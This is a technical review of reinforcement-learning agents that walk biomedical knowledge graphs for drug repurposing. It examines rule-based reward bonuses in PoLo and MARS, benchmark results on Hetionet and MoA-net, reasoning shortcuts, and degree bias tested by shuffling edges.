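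The rules affect only the reward. After training, the agent walks the graph without using the rules, and any influence they had is in its weights.

### From paths to a ranking

At test time, the system uses beam search instead of random choice. It extends the most probable partial paths by one step, keeps the best of the results, and repeats. Das and colleagues kept 50 paths at a time. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For the query (A, treats, ?), an agent might find these three paths:

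| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| A → nausea → C → Y | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| A → P → X → stay at X | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.22 |
| A → nausea → B → X | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.11 |

If we score each disease by the probability of its best path, the wrong answer, Y, ranks first. The side-effect rule supports both diseases, through C for Y and through B for X, so the rule's confidence can't explain why Y ranks above X. Liu and colleagues likewise note that PoLo's policy determines the ranking, even when they keep only the paths that match a rule.

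Pruning can still change the result. If the list contained only the protein rule, the pruned ranking would drop both paths through nausea and put X first. Pruning would also remove any correct answer that the agent reached only by unlisted paths. In MINERVA's evaluation, a disease that no path reaches gets an infinite rank, so it adds nothing to the MRR.

### PoLo's results on Hetionet

In 2021, Liu and colleagues divided Hetionet's 755 known treatments into 483 for training, 121 for validation and 151 for testing. The methods they compared included AnyBURL, which made predictions with rules it had mined itself; the embedding model TransE; and pLogicNet, which combines embeddings with logical rules.

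| Method | Hits@1 | Hits@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.099 | 0.444 | 0.205 |
| AnyBURL | 0.229 | 0.553 | 0.322 |
| pLogicNet | 0.225 | 0.523 | 0.333 |
| MINERVA | 0.264 | 0.593 | 0.370 |
| PoLo | 0.314 | 0.609 | 0.402 |
| PoLo (pruned) | 0.337 | 0.641 | 0.430 |

Liu and colleagues report a 16.2% gain in MRR over the best competing method, but this compares PoLo's pruned score with MINERVA's standard score. If both use the standard score, the gain is about 9%. The test set also has only 151 queries, and PoLo leads MINERVA by seven or eight of them in Hits@1 and by two or three in Hits@10.

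Edwards, Nilsson and colleagues at AstraZeneca (2021), in *Explainable Biomedical Recommendations via Reinforcement Learning Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs*, criticized the small test set and the uneven use of pruning. They reran MINERVA and PoLo on Hetionet with five different splits of the data. The average MRR was 0.391 for MINERVA and 0.406 for PoLo, with standard errors of 0.034 and 0.015, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also reported "pruned" scores of 0.463 and 0.479, but their pruning removes answers of the wrong type, such as a gene when the query asks for a disease, and does not use rules. On two larger company graphs, PoLo's lead by this measure was 0.007 and 0.002.

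The later study's TransE model scored 0.312, far above the 0.205 in the original comparison, which suggests that tuning explains some of the gap between path agents and embedding models. The path agents still did best at drug repurposing on Hetionet in both studies, but the evidence that the rule reward adds much accuracy is weaker.

The rules can also be useful without an agent. In the 2020 workshop paper, AnyBURL scored an MRR of 0.210 with its own rules. Only one of its rules for predicting treatments had a body of two or more edges. Given the ten metapaths on PoLo's list, AnyBURL scored 0.354, almost the same as MINERVA's 0.357. The early version of PoLo scored 0.396.

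PoLo's advantage over AnyBURL didn't carry over to general benchmarks, where PoLo used rules that AnyBURL had mined. On FB15k-237, PoLo scored 0.302 and AnyBURL 0.432. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, PoLo scored 0.461 and AnyBURL 0.527. Liu and colleagues suggest that few metapaths recur often enough in FB15k-237 for the agent to learn them well.

### Other rules and other rewards

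PoLo's list of rules came from an earlier study of Hetionet, but most graphs have no such study. Later in 2021, Drancé, Boudin and colleagues, in *Neuro-symbolic XAI for Computational Drug Repurposing*, used AnyBURL to mine both the rules and their scores from OREGANO, a biomedical graph with about 362,000 nodes. They gave PoLo 630 rules for predicting treatments and got an MRR of 0.498, but the agent used only ten of the rules, one of them 600,000 times and the next most common 21,000 times.

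Having many high-scoring rules did not guarantee accuracy either. For the relation "is affecting", between drugs and genes, AnyBURL supplied 399 rules with a top score of 0.42, but PoLo's MRR was only 0.004. Drancé and colleagues suggest keeping only the mined rules that are medically plausible, or having clinicians write the rules.

*Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita, 2025) introduces REx, a more recent system that uses no list of rules. REx builds on MINERVA's policy, but its purpose is to explain a proposed treatment. The walk stops as soon as it reaches the disease, so the agent doesn't need to stay put. The reward multiplies two numbers, one for whether the path reached the disease and one for how informative its nodes are. In the simplest version, a node's information content is −log(degree / number of triples in the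 graph), so high-degree nodes count for less. On the small graph, using natural logarithms, the path from A to X through P would score 1.49 and the path through nausea and B would score 1.36. The mechanistic path scores higher only because nausea has more edges than P. In another graph, a path through a rare side effect could score higher than one through a well-studied protein.

### Where the transparency stops

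Das and colleagues describe MINERVA's paths as an "interpretable provenance" for its predictions, and Liu and colleagues say that explicit paths make such methods naturally transparent. The paths are also useful for finding bad data. For example, when Edwards and colleagues used MINERVA to predict which genes a drug binds, it linked the cholesterol drug simvastatin to the gene UGT1A1 through enzyme genes that the graph listed as binding simvastatin. Those genes are involved in processing the drug, but the drug doesn't bind to them, so a scientist who saw the path could dismiss the prediction and correct the graph.

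But the path doesn't show why the agent chose those edges over others. The formula for the edge scores makes this precise. Split v into the part that multiplies the relation's embedding, vᵣ, and the part that multiplies the destination's embedding, vₑ:

score = r·vᵣ + e′·vₑ

Nausea has four inverse "causes" edges, to A, B, C and D. The relation is the same for all four, so the first term is the same and the scores differ only because of the drugs' embeddings. In the ranking example, the agent went from nausea to C with probability 0.5 and to B with probability 0.2, which is why Y ranked above X. The side-effect rule does not distinguish between B and C. The embeddings might favour C because it resembles A in some pharmacologically relevant way, or because walks through C often earned a reward in training, whichever drug they started from. The displayed path would be the same in either case.

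Some evidence suggests that embeddings can make a large difference. Edwards and colleagues retrained MINERVA using embeddings from TransE, again to predict which genes a drug binds. Its MRR on Hetionet rose from 0.296 to 0.350, and Hits@1, the share of queries for which it ranked a right gene first, rose from 0.186 to 0.327. The graph and the form of the explanations stayed the same. Das and colleagues had tried something similar with embeddings from another model, ComplEx, and found no significant improvement, but their two graphs had only about 100 entities each.

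An agent with no entity embeddings would be easier to interpret. It would choose between relations, which are what a rule specifies, and would have to treat nausea's four edges alike. But it could no longer pick out the drugs most relevant to A, an ability that may partly explain these agents' accuracy.

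## Why the agent learns associative paths

The weights of a path agent are hard to interpret, but the rewards and the graph that shaped them are not. On MoA-net, DeLong and colleagues gave MARS six mechanistic rules and a bonus for following them. Most of the paths they recorded followed none of the six. Instead they had this form:

induces(Drug₁, Process₂) ← induces(Drug₁, Process₁) ∧ induces(Drug₂, Process₁) ∧ induces(Drug₂, Process₂)

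We call this the shared-process pattern. It was not on the list, so the agent received no bonus for it. The agent probably favored it because it led to correct answers more often than the mechanistic rules did and could be found sooner.

### When an unlisted path earns more

MARS adds the bonus only after a right answer. A hit by a listed rule with weight w therefore earns 1 + λw, a hit by any other path earns 1, and a miss earns 0. Suppose that walks following a mechanistic rule hit with probability pₘ, and that walks following the shared-process pattern hit with probability pₐ. The average rewards are

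mechanistic: pₘ(1 + λw)

associative: pₐ

so the associative path earns more whenever

pₐ / pₘ > 1 + λw

DeLong and colleagues started every rule's weight at 0.5 and tried λ = 5, 8 and 10. With λ = 10, the threshold is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, so the associative path must hit more than six times as often as the mechanistic path to have a higher average reward. If the associative path hits on 30% of walks and the mechanistic path on 4%, their average rewards per walk are 0.30 and 0.24. If the mechanistic rate rises to 6%, that path's average reward rises to 0.36, which is higher than the associative path's. With λ = 5, the threshold is 3.5.

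A larger λ raises the threshold, but the bonus multiplies the mechanistic hit rate, so it has no effect on a rule that never reaches a correct answer. PoLo's other setting, which also adds the bonus after wrong answers, would remove this problem. At λ = 10 and w = 0.5, every mechanistic walk would receive a reward of at least 5, and no unlisted path could receive more than 1. However, only one-sixth of the maximum reward would then depend on the answer being correct.

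The threshold also changes during training because MARS adjusts the rule weights. When a rule's weight falls, an associative path needs a smaller hit rate advantage.

### Why early hits matter

An agent gets better at the paths it practises, so the hit rates in this calculation change. The invented figures below, again with a bonus of 5, show how this can lead the agent to the worse policy.

| Stage | Mechanistic hit rate | Average reward | Associative hit rate | Average reward |
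|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 1% | 0.06 | 10% | 0.10 |
| After practice | 10% | 0.60 | 30% | 0.30 |

With practice, the mechanistic rule would earn twice as much. But REINFORCE uses the rewards the agent earns now. If the agent starts by splitting its walks evenly between the two kinds of path, its average reward is 0.08, which we can take as the baseline. The average mechanistic walk earns 0.02 less than the baseline, and the average associative walk earns 0.02 more. Training therefore makes mechanistic walks less probable, so the agent gets less practice at them, and their hit rate may never reach 10%.

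Luck makes this worse, because at a hit rate of 1%, an agent that takes 100 mechanistic walks has a 37% chance of missing every time. Until the first hit, the bonus has no effect on training, and each miss makes the agent slightly less likely to take that path again because the reward of 0 is below the baseline. The entropy term, which favours varied choices, slows this decline but does not help the agent identify which neglected paths are worth trying.

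Before anyone gave these agents a list of rules, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* (Lin, Socher and Xiong, 2018) described the similar problem of "spurious" paths, which reach the right answer only by coincidence. In its example, an agent looking for Obama's birthplace goes from Obama to McCain, who endorsed him, then to the United States, where McCain lives, and then backwards along a "located in" edge to Hawaii. The path reaches the right answer even though McCain's endorsement is not evidence of where Obama was born.

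Lin and colleagues argued that spurious paths usually outnumber good ones, so the agent often finds them first and REINFORCE then biases it towards them. Nodes with many incoming or outgoing edges often make the problem worse. Their remedy, action dropout, hides a random selection of the available edges at each training step, so the agent can't always choose the same one. Removing action dropout from their system lowered the validation MRR on all five of their graphs, from 0.382 to 0.310 on FB15k-237 and from 0.788 to 0.761 on NELL-995, where the effect was smallest. This is good evidence that wider exploration improves accuracy, but weaker evidence that the paths became more relevant, because MRR measures only how highly the correct answers are ranked.

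*GMH* (2020), a later paper on longer walks, argues that random dropout does not distinguish good paths from bad ones, and that the number of paths grows exponentially with distance. It proposes keeping higher-scoring edges more often, which helps only to the extent that the scores track relevance.

Lin and colleagues also pointed out that the agent gets no reward for a correct answer that is missing from the graph. They used an embedding model to give partial rewards for such answers. The same problem arises on MoA-net, where only 6% of drug–process pairs have a recorded link. If a mechanistic path leads to a process that the drug affects, but the effect is unrecorded, MARS treats the walk as a miss.

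### Lost among the proteins

The table counts most of the edges among MoA-net's 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 processes, but leaves out those between drugs and proteins, about 13 per drug. All the averages are rough because the edges are not spread evenly.

| Relation | Edges | Rough average |
|---|---|---|
| Protein –interacts→ Protein | 86,786 | 9 outgoing edges per protein |
| Protein –participates→ Process | 4,325 | 0.5 per protein, 50 per process |
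| Drug –induces→ Process | 1,622 | 5 per drug, 19 per process |

DeLong and colleagues used 60% of the drug–process links for training. That leaves about 970 links, or three per drug and 11 per process.

The longest mechanistic rules go from a drug through three proteins to a process. A drug has about 13 choices for the first protein, and each protein has about 9.3 onward interactions, which gives roughly 13 × 9.3 × 9.3 ≈ 1,100 chains of three proteins. Only about six of these chains end at a protein that participates in a given process. Even if the agent has learned the right order of relations, it will reach that process at most about once in 185 walks, or 0.5% of the time, until it learns which proteins to choose. Many of its walks won't reach any process, because there are only 4,325 participation edges for 9,301 proteins, so more than half of the proteins have none.

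The shared-process pattern is much easier to complete because it never enters the protein network and its last step always ends at a process. If all 86 processes were equally common answers, a random walk of this form would reach the correct one about once in 86 tries, or 1.2% of the time. That is twice the mechanistic rate but far below the threshold of 6.

Popular processes can close the gap. The last step crosses an "induces" edge, so these walks tend to end at processes with many such edges. These processes are also the right answers to many queries, because each training query is an "induces" edge. Suppose ten processes share half of the "induces" edges equally and the other 76 share the rest. A walk that ends by crossing a random "induces" edge then hits about 2.8% of the time, even if the two drugs have nothing else in common. If the agent learns to always end at one of the ten, it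 hits 5% of the time, which is about nine times the mechanistic rate and enough to pass the threshold.

An agent could easily learn to do this. In the example, each popular process would have about 49 training links, so at least one of the drugs that share a process with the starting drug will usually link to that popular process. The second drug then serves only as a route to a common answer. DeLong and colleagues took the drug–process links from a database of laboratory assays, so some processes may be common answers simply because laboratories test for them often.

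These figures describe an agent that chooses among proteins or drugs at random. Training should raise both hit rates, and the mechanistic rate would also be higher if the popular processes had more participating proteins than average. The shared-process pattern would hit more often than in the example if drugs that induce one process in common tend to share others. The calculation shows that the associative path can pass the threshold without any such pharmacological information, but it doesn't show that this happened in MARS.

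DeLong and colleagues found that MARS consistently gave lower weights to rules with two protein interactions in a row. They similarly concluded that the agent had trouble navigating among the proteins and was avoiding them.

### What the inverse edges add

The shared-process pattern needs one of MoA-net's inverse edges, because only inverse edges lead out of a process. The inverse of "induces" lets an agent that has reached Process₁ move to another drug and try again.

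Inverse edges also make the mechanistic search harder by doubling the number of interaction edges at an average protein to about 19. With the protein's few links to drugs and processes and the option of staying put, the agent has about 20 choices, of which on average only 0.5 lead to a process. An untrained agent that enters the protein network therefore moves to a process only about once in 44 steps, and it has four steps in all.

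DeLong and colleagues removed the inverse edges to test their role. Without them, MARS's standard MRR was consistently below 0.1, which the researchers took as confirmation that the agent had relied on associative paths.

The result also shows that the incentive is only part of the explanation. Without inverse edges, the shared-process pattern was impossible and nothing offered a stronger incentive than the mechanistic rules, yet the agent still did badly. It seems to have had trouble finding the mechanistic paths at all. Some failures may also have been unavoidable, because an agent can answer a query only if a directed path of at most four edges connects the drug to the process.

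### A listed rule in PoLo, an unlisted one in MARS

PoLo's agent also settled on an associative path, but that path followed the side-effect rule, which was on its list. When both paths are on the list, the associative one earns more if

pₐ / pₘ > (1 + λsₘ) / (1 + λsₐ)

where sₘ and sₐ are the scores of the two rules. Compare the side-effect rule (0.058) with the borderline rule about genes associated with a disease (0.184). At λ = 5 the threshold is 1.92 / 1.29, or about 1.5, far lower than the 6 that applies to MARS.

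Liu and colleagues report hit rates that complicate this explanation. In testing, 37.3% of PoLo's paths followed the side-effect rule, and 16.9% of those reached a correct disease. Across all ten rules, the figures were 41.7% and 19.0%. The other nine rules therefore accounted for only about 4% of the paths, but those paths reached a correct disease roughly 37% of the time. They also usually earned a larger bonus.

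So the average reward per walk cannot explain why the agent used the side-effect rule so much. The agent may have used the other rules only for compounds where they worked well, in which case their hit rate would have fallen with wider use. Or it may have found the side-effect paths early and never explored the alternatives enough. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because that depends on which paths were available for each compound.

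The bonus may have had little effect on whether the agent learned associative paths. MINERVA, which has no bonus, followed one of the same ten metapaths in 36.9% of its test paths, less than five percentage points below PoLo.

The agents in PoLo and MARS may have been doing much the same thing. In both, the agent's most common path goes from the drug to something it shares with a second drug, and then to a known use or effect of that second drug. PoLo's path matched a rule on the list, so the pruned score was high and the agent appeared to be using its rules. The MARS path matched no rule, and the pruned scores were consistently lower than the standard ones.

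### Reasoning shortcuts in theory

DeLong and colleagues call MARS's behaviour a reasoning shortcut, a term from a different kind of neurosymbolic system. In these systems, a neural network predicts concepts from a raw input such as an image, and a fixed rule derives a label from the concepts. The training data usually contain the correct labels but not the concepts.

The standard example is adding handwritten digits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with only two training examples: a pair of images showing 4 and 5, labelled 9, and a pair showing 3 and 2, labelled 5. The network can learn to read all four digits correctly. But it can also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get the correct sums, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

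Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit the training data, and 59 of them are wrong. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the data rules out all 59. The first new sum determines the reading of 5, which determines 4 and 3. The reading of 3 then determines 2.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Write g for the true concepts in an example, α for the way the network reads them, and β for the rule that turns concepts into a label. If the network reads each concept with certainty, a shortcut is any incorrect α for which

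β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. In the digit example, β is addition and 59 incorrect readings satisfy the equation.

The labels and the rule cannot determine the concepts if several combinations of concepts give the same label and the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping from inputs to concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) makes the same point about knowledge that allows the right label to follow from wrong concepts. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the inputs are the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the label records whether the two bits differ. Even if the training data include all four pairs, a network that can map each pair to any of the four has 16 mappings that fit the labels, and 15 of them are wrong.

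A less flexible network can rule out some shortcuts. If a single classifier reads each bit separately, the only wrong reading left is the one that swaps 0 and 1. For the addition of all ten digits, such a classifier leaves no shortcut, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. DeLong and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a network that confuses 2 and 3. That error preserves the sum 2 + 3 but would turn 2 + 2 into 6, so it can persist only if the training data are incomplete or the network reads the two images together.

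For larger tasks, it is hard to tell in advance whether a shortcut exists. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Checking that no two concepts can be swapped is not enough, since a shortcut can rotate three or more concepts and still give the right labels.

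Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors. The last column of the table suggests what corresponds to each in MARS.

| Factor | Adding digits | MARS on MoA-net |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Several pairs of digits have the same sum | Many kinds of path lead to the same process |
| Training data | A few sums leave some digits undetermined | Popular processes are the answer to many queries |
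| Training objective | Only the sum counts | The answer counts, and the bonus depends on it |
| What the network can learn | Reading both images together allows more errors | Inverse edges allow associative paths |

### Where the analogy breaks

A digit network's mistake is to misidentify the concept an image shows. A path agent doesn't have this problem, because every node and relation in the graph is already labelled. When it goes from one drug to a process and then to another drug, each step corresponds to a recorded triple, so the agent hasn't mistaken a drug for a protein or "induces" for "interacts". Marconato, Morettin and colleagues note that most neurosymbolic work on reinforcement learning uses symbolic observations of this kind, which don't require the agent to ground any concepts.

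The formal definition also requires a shortcut to be an optimum of training. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues exclude errors that better learning or more examples could correct, and the associative policy in MARS may be one of those. If a well-practised agent could earn more from the mechanistic rules, as in the invented figures above, then training got stuck on a worse policy, and the remedy would be easier exploration. If the associative path still hits more than 1 + λw times as often as the mechanistic one after practice, then it earns more reward and more training won't remove it. The remedy would then be a different reward or graph.

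Marconato, Morettin and colleagues give a closer example from question answering, in which a system must name the city in the Orange Free State where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The intended reasoning identifies Tolkien and then looks up his birthplace. A system can instead answer "Bloemfontein" because the question mentions the Orange Free State, which skips the intended reasoning without misreading the question. They suggest that such cases may be related to "joint" reasoning shortcuts, in which a system learns its rules as well as its concepts and can get either wrong, but nobody has yet made the connection precise.

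Whether an associative path is a shortcut therefore depends on the researchers' goal. Liu and colleagues wanted to find new uses for existing drugs and included the side-effect rule in their list, so an agent that follows it is reasoning as they intended. DeLong and colleagues wanted to find mechanisms of action and deliberately left out associative patterns, so for them the same kind of path is a shortcut even when each fact on it is true and the answer is correct. They acknowledge that they cannot determine whether associative patterns always reflect shortcuts.

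Degree bias is a problem for both purposes. If the agent passes through a second drug only to reach a process with many connections, it isn't using the similarity between the two drugs, and the path is a poor explanation even for someone who wanted an associative one. The path looks the same whether or not the similarity mattered, so DeLong and colleagues shuffled the graph's edges while keeping every node's degree.

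## Removing the rule and shuffling the graph

To find out what drives a trained agent, DeLong and colleagues altered both the rules and the graph, retrained the agent and looked at what changed. They removed the side-effect rule from PoLo's list to test whether the agent needed the reward for that rule. They also shuffled the edges of MoA-net to test whether accuracy depends on which nodes the edges connect, or only on how many edges each node has.

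### The rule that PoLo followed most

PoLo's agent followed the side-effect rule in 37.3% of its test paths, despite the rule's small bonus. MINERVA gets no bonus for following rules, but Liu and colleagues found that it followed the ten listed metapaths almost as often as PoLo did (36.9% of paths versus 41.7%). The side-effect rule accounted for nearly nine-tenths of PoLo's rule-following paths and probably most of MINERVA's.

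An agent can easily find this path in Hetionet without a bonus. Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues (2017) introduced the graph in *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* and counted 138,944 "causes" edges between compounds and side effects. These are more than two-thirds of the edges that touch a compound, so an untrained agent will often step to a side effect first. Side effects connect only to compounds, and the only edges from a compound to a disease are "treats" and "palliates". A three-step walk that goes through a side effect and ends at a disease must therefore follow either the side-effect rule or the same path with "palliates" as its last edge.

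### Retraining PoLo without the rule

DeLong and colleagues retrained PoLo on Hetionet with the original parameters and data splits but a different list of rules. The new list contained all directed metapaths of up to four edges and left out the side-effect rule.

| Metric | Published PoLo, with the side-effect rule | Retrained PoLo, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hits@1 | 0.314 | 0.328 ± 0.046 |
| Hits@3 | 0.428 | 0.465 ± 0.037 |
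| Hits@10 | 0.609 | 0.656 ± 0.044 |
| MRR | 0.402 | 0.431 ± 0.035 |

The published figures are averages over five training runs, while the new ones are averages over four and include standard deviations. Accuracy did not fall when the rule was removed. DeLong and colleagues conclude that the rule may be a plausible explanation of the model but does not necessarily guide its training. The path that PoLo displays still accurately records the agent's walk, but the result weakens the claim that rewarding this rule made the agent accurate.

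This conclusion is probably right, especially given MINERVA's 36.9%. But the experiment is weaker than a clean ablation, which would remove one component and leave everything else unchanged.

The main problem is that the whole list of rules changed, so if removing the side-effect rule did some harm, the new rules may have made up for it. It is also unclear what the new rules were. DeLong and colleagues label them mechanistic, but Himmelstein and colleagues define every relation in Hetionet except gene regulation as undirected. As Liu and colleagues order the triples, an edge can enter a disease only from a compound or another disease, so a path with no inverse edges can't reach a disease through a gene. If "directed" rules out inverse edges, the list would contain only chains of "resembles", "treats" and "palliates" edges, which aren't mechanisms. If it allows an inverse edge where the biology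 runs that way, the list could include the path from a compound to a gene it binds, and from there to a disease associated with that gene. The side-effect rule is absent either way, but the experiment can't show that mechanistic rules train PoLo as well as associative ones do.

Some of the new rules may also have had no effect. PoLo's agent takes three steps, so if the "same parameters" included that limit, no walk could match a four-edge rule.

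The comparison is also noisy. A standard deviation of 0.035 over four runs gives a standard error of about 0.018, and Liu and colleagues report standard errors of 0.006 to 0.018 for their averages. The gain of 0.029 in MRR is thus 1.2 to 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, so chance could easily have produced it. With 151 test queries, the gain in Hits@1 amounts to about two queries. DeLong and colleagues also compared their runs with published figures instead of rerunning the original list alongside the new one, so a difference in software could also have shifted the scores.

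The runs are better evidence that accuracy didn't fall by much. If the reward for the side-effect rule had produced PoLo's entire lead over MINERVA, removing the rule should have lowered the MRR to about 0.370. The retrained agent scored 0.431, which is hard to explain by chance, though the new rules could have compensated for the loss of the old one.

Accuracy is also an indirect test of what the agent learned from the reward. DeLong and colleagues report only Hits@k and MRR for the retrained agent, not which paths it followed. It may have kept using the side-effect path without a bonus, or switched to other paths that worked just as well. Comparing the share of paths that follow the side-effect rule before and after its removal would show which of these happened.

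### Whether the reward does anything at all

PoLo's lead over MINERVA is the obvious counter-evidence. The lead in MRR was 0.032 in the main paper and 0.039 in the earlier workshop paper, where Liu and colleagues called the gains "highly significant". Their standard errors ranged from 0.007 to 0.020, so the workshop gap could be between 1.4 and nearly 4 times the standard error of the difference. The lead shrank to 0.015 when Edwards and colleagues averaged over five splits of Hetionet. On a trimmed version of MoA-net, DeLong and colleagues found that MINERVA scored higher, with an MRR of 0.450 compared with 0.387 for PoLo.

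PoLo also had an advantage in tuning. Liu and colleagues tuned both agents, but PoLo's search space was ten times as large because it had two extra settings, the size of the bonus (five values) and whether the bonus required a correct answer (two values). Picking the best of more configurations tends to give a better score even if the extra settings do nothing useful.

Changes during training are stronger evidence that the reward had some effect. Liu and colleagues tracked rule accuracy, the share of rule-following paths that end at a correct disease. PoLo and MINERVA had similar rule accuracy until around epoch 20, when PoLo's rose well above MINERVA's. Around the same time, PoLo's pruned Hits@1 on the validation data rose, while MINERVA's fell.

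The difference was smaller in testing, where rule accuracy was 19.0% for PoLo and 17.6% for MINERVA. Multiplying each agent's rule accuracy by its share of rule-following paths gives the share of all paths that both follow a rule and reach a correct disease:

PoLo: 0.417 × 0.190 = 7.9%

MINERVA: 0.369 × 0.176 = 6.5%

PoLo therefore found about a fifth more of these paths. A little over half of the increase came from following rules more often, and the rest from following them more accurately. The agents took 100 paths for each query, and paths for the same compound tend to resemble each other, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for the same number of independent paths.

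Liu and colleagues suggest that the bonus acts as regularization, meaning that it discourages the model from memorizing its training examples. With only 483 training treatments, an agent could memorize a route from one compound to one disease, which would earn rewards in training but not help with a new compound. A bonus for metapaths that recur across many compounds makes such one-off routes relatively less rewarding. Memorization would explain the fall in MINERVA's validation score.

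This idea is compatible with the ablation. If the bonus works by favouring recurring patterns in general, exchanging one reasonable list for another may change little. The reward would then improve the agent without any particular rule being responsible. That would be a good reason to keep the reward, but it wouldn't justify telling a pharmacologist that the side-effect rule guided the model.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

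A few more training runs could distinguish these possibilities. The table gives the expected results for three cases: the reward taught the agent the side-effect path, a bonus helps regardless of which paths earn it, or the bonus has no effect.

| Change, with all else fixed | The reward taught the path | Any bonus helps | The bonus has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set λ = 0 | Agent uses the path much less | Accuracy falls | No change |
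| Remove only the side-effect rule | Agent uses the path much less | Little change | No change |
| Give the ten scores to randomly chosen metapaths | Agent uses the path much less | Accuracy holds | No change |
| Raise the rule's score from 0.058 to 0.446 | Agent uses the path more | Little change | No change |

MINERVA is already close to PoLo with λ = 0, and its results are evidence against the idea that PoLo learned the path from the reward. Liu and colleagues tuned the two agents separately, so a cleaner test would set λ to 0 and keep PoLo's other settings.

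Replacing the rules with random metapaths would be especially informative. The random metapaths should be about as common in the graph as the originals, because the agent can't earn a bonus for a path it never finds. If accuracy stays the same, the content of the rules doesn't matter. If it falls to MINERVA's level, the rules contain useful information as a group, even if no single rule is essential.

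Varying the scores tests whether a larger reward has a larger effect. A rule that the agent rarely follows, such as the one about genes associated with a disease, would suit this test better than the side-effect rule, which the agent already follows so often. If the agent still ignores the rarely followed rule when its bonus is several times larger, the reward does little to guide the agent.

All these comparisons should use standard scores, because changing the list changes the pruned scores even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

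### How to shuffle a graph

Shuffling the graph, unlike removing a rule, keeps the rules and changes the facts. The aim is to randomize which nodes the edges connect while preserving each node's degree. DeLong and colleagues used the XSwap algorithm, in the version from *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* by Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024).

Take three drugs (E, F and G), three processes (S, T and U) and four "induces" edges: E–S, E–T, F–S and G–U. XSwap repeatedly picks two edges at random and exchanges their ends:

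1. It picks E–T and G–U, which would become E–U and G–T. Neither edge exists yet, so the swap goes ahead. The graph is now E–S, E–U, F–S, G–T.
2. It picks E–U and F–S, which would become E–S and F–U. The graph already contains E–S, so the algorithm rejects the swap.
3. It picks F–S and G–T, which become F–T and G–S. The graph is now E–S, E–U, F–T, G–S.

After the shuffle, drug E and process S still have two edges each, and drugs F and G and processes T and U still have one each. Only the E–S edge remains from the original graph. E and F no longer share a process, so if sharing one reflected a real similarity between the two drugs, the graph no longer contains that information.

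On a real graph, the algorithm keeps making such swaps until the share of original edges stops falling. Dense graphs need more attempts per edge. Users can forbid swaps that connect a node to itself, which matters for relations such as protein interactions. On a graph with several relations, Zietz and colleagues recommend shuffling each relation separately. A drug with five "induces" edges and 13 edges to proteins then keeps those numbers, and no swap can put a protein where a process belongs.

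If a method does better on the real graph than on shuffled copies, it must be using information the shuffle destroys. If it does equally well on both, the information the shuffle preserves is enough to explain its score.

### How well degree alone predicts edges

The shuffled copies also show how likely each edge is from degree alone. Zietz and colleagues call this probability the edge prior and estimate it as the share of shuffled graphs that contain the edge. Exactly five graphs have the same degrees as the four-edge example. If the shuffle is equally likely to produce each of them, E–S has a prior of 4/5, E–T has 3/5 and F–T has 1/5. One could therefore guess that E induces S knowing only how many edges each has.

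For larger graphs, Zietz and colleagues give an approximate formula, where u and v are the degrees of the two nodes and m is the number of edges:

P = uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²)

MoA-net has 1,622 "induces" edges. For a drug with five of these edges, the formula gives a 25% chance of a link to a process with 80 of them, but less than a 1% chance of a link to a process with three. An agent can therefore make a good guess by learning only which processes have many of these edges.

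Zietz and colleagues tested the edge prior on the 20 relations in Hetionet that have at least 2,000 edges, which excludes "treats", with only 755. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with no edge, so random guessing gives 0.5. They computed the prior from 70% of the edges and used it to predict the other 30%. The AUROC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 relations.

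Degree was much less useful when the two sets of edges came from different kinds of research. Zietz and colleagues computed the prior from a protein interaction network that drew on published studies, and it did no better than guessing at predicting interactions from systematic laboratory screens. For interactions between genes and the proteins that regulate them, the AUROC was 0.59. In published networks, a protein's degree partly reflects how much scientists have studied it. A method that relies on degree can therefore predict held-out edges from one database but not what a new experiment will find. Zietz and colleagues point out that drug repurposing has the same problem, since the known treatments are unlikely to be a random sample of all the treatments that would work.

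Common ways of testing link prediction make degree look more useful than it is. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 26 methods on 90 graphs in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*. A method that only multiplied the degrees of the two nodes had an average AUROC of 0.83 and beat more than half of the other methods.

The reason is the way researchers choose the test pairs. They usually pick true edges at random, and a node with 50 edges is 50 times as likely to appear in such a pick as a node with one. They make up the pairs with no edge by picking nodes at random, which does not favour high-degree nodes. The true edges therefore stand out by degree. Aiyappa and colleagues derive the effect for graphs whose degrees follow a log-normal distribution, and their expression simplifies to

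AUROC = Φ(σ)

where σ is the spread of the logarithm of degree and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A spread of 1 gives 0.84, and a spread of 2 gives 0.98. When Aiyappa and colleagues chose the pairs with no edge in a way that favoured high-degree nodes equally, the degree method's average fell to 0.54, the lowest of the 26.

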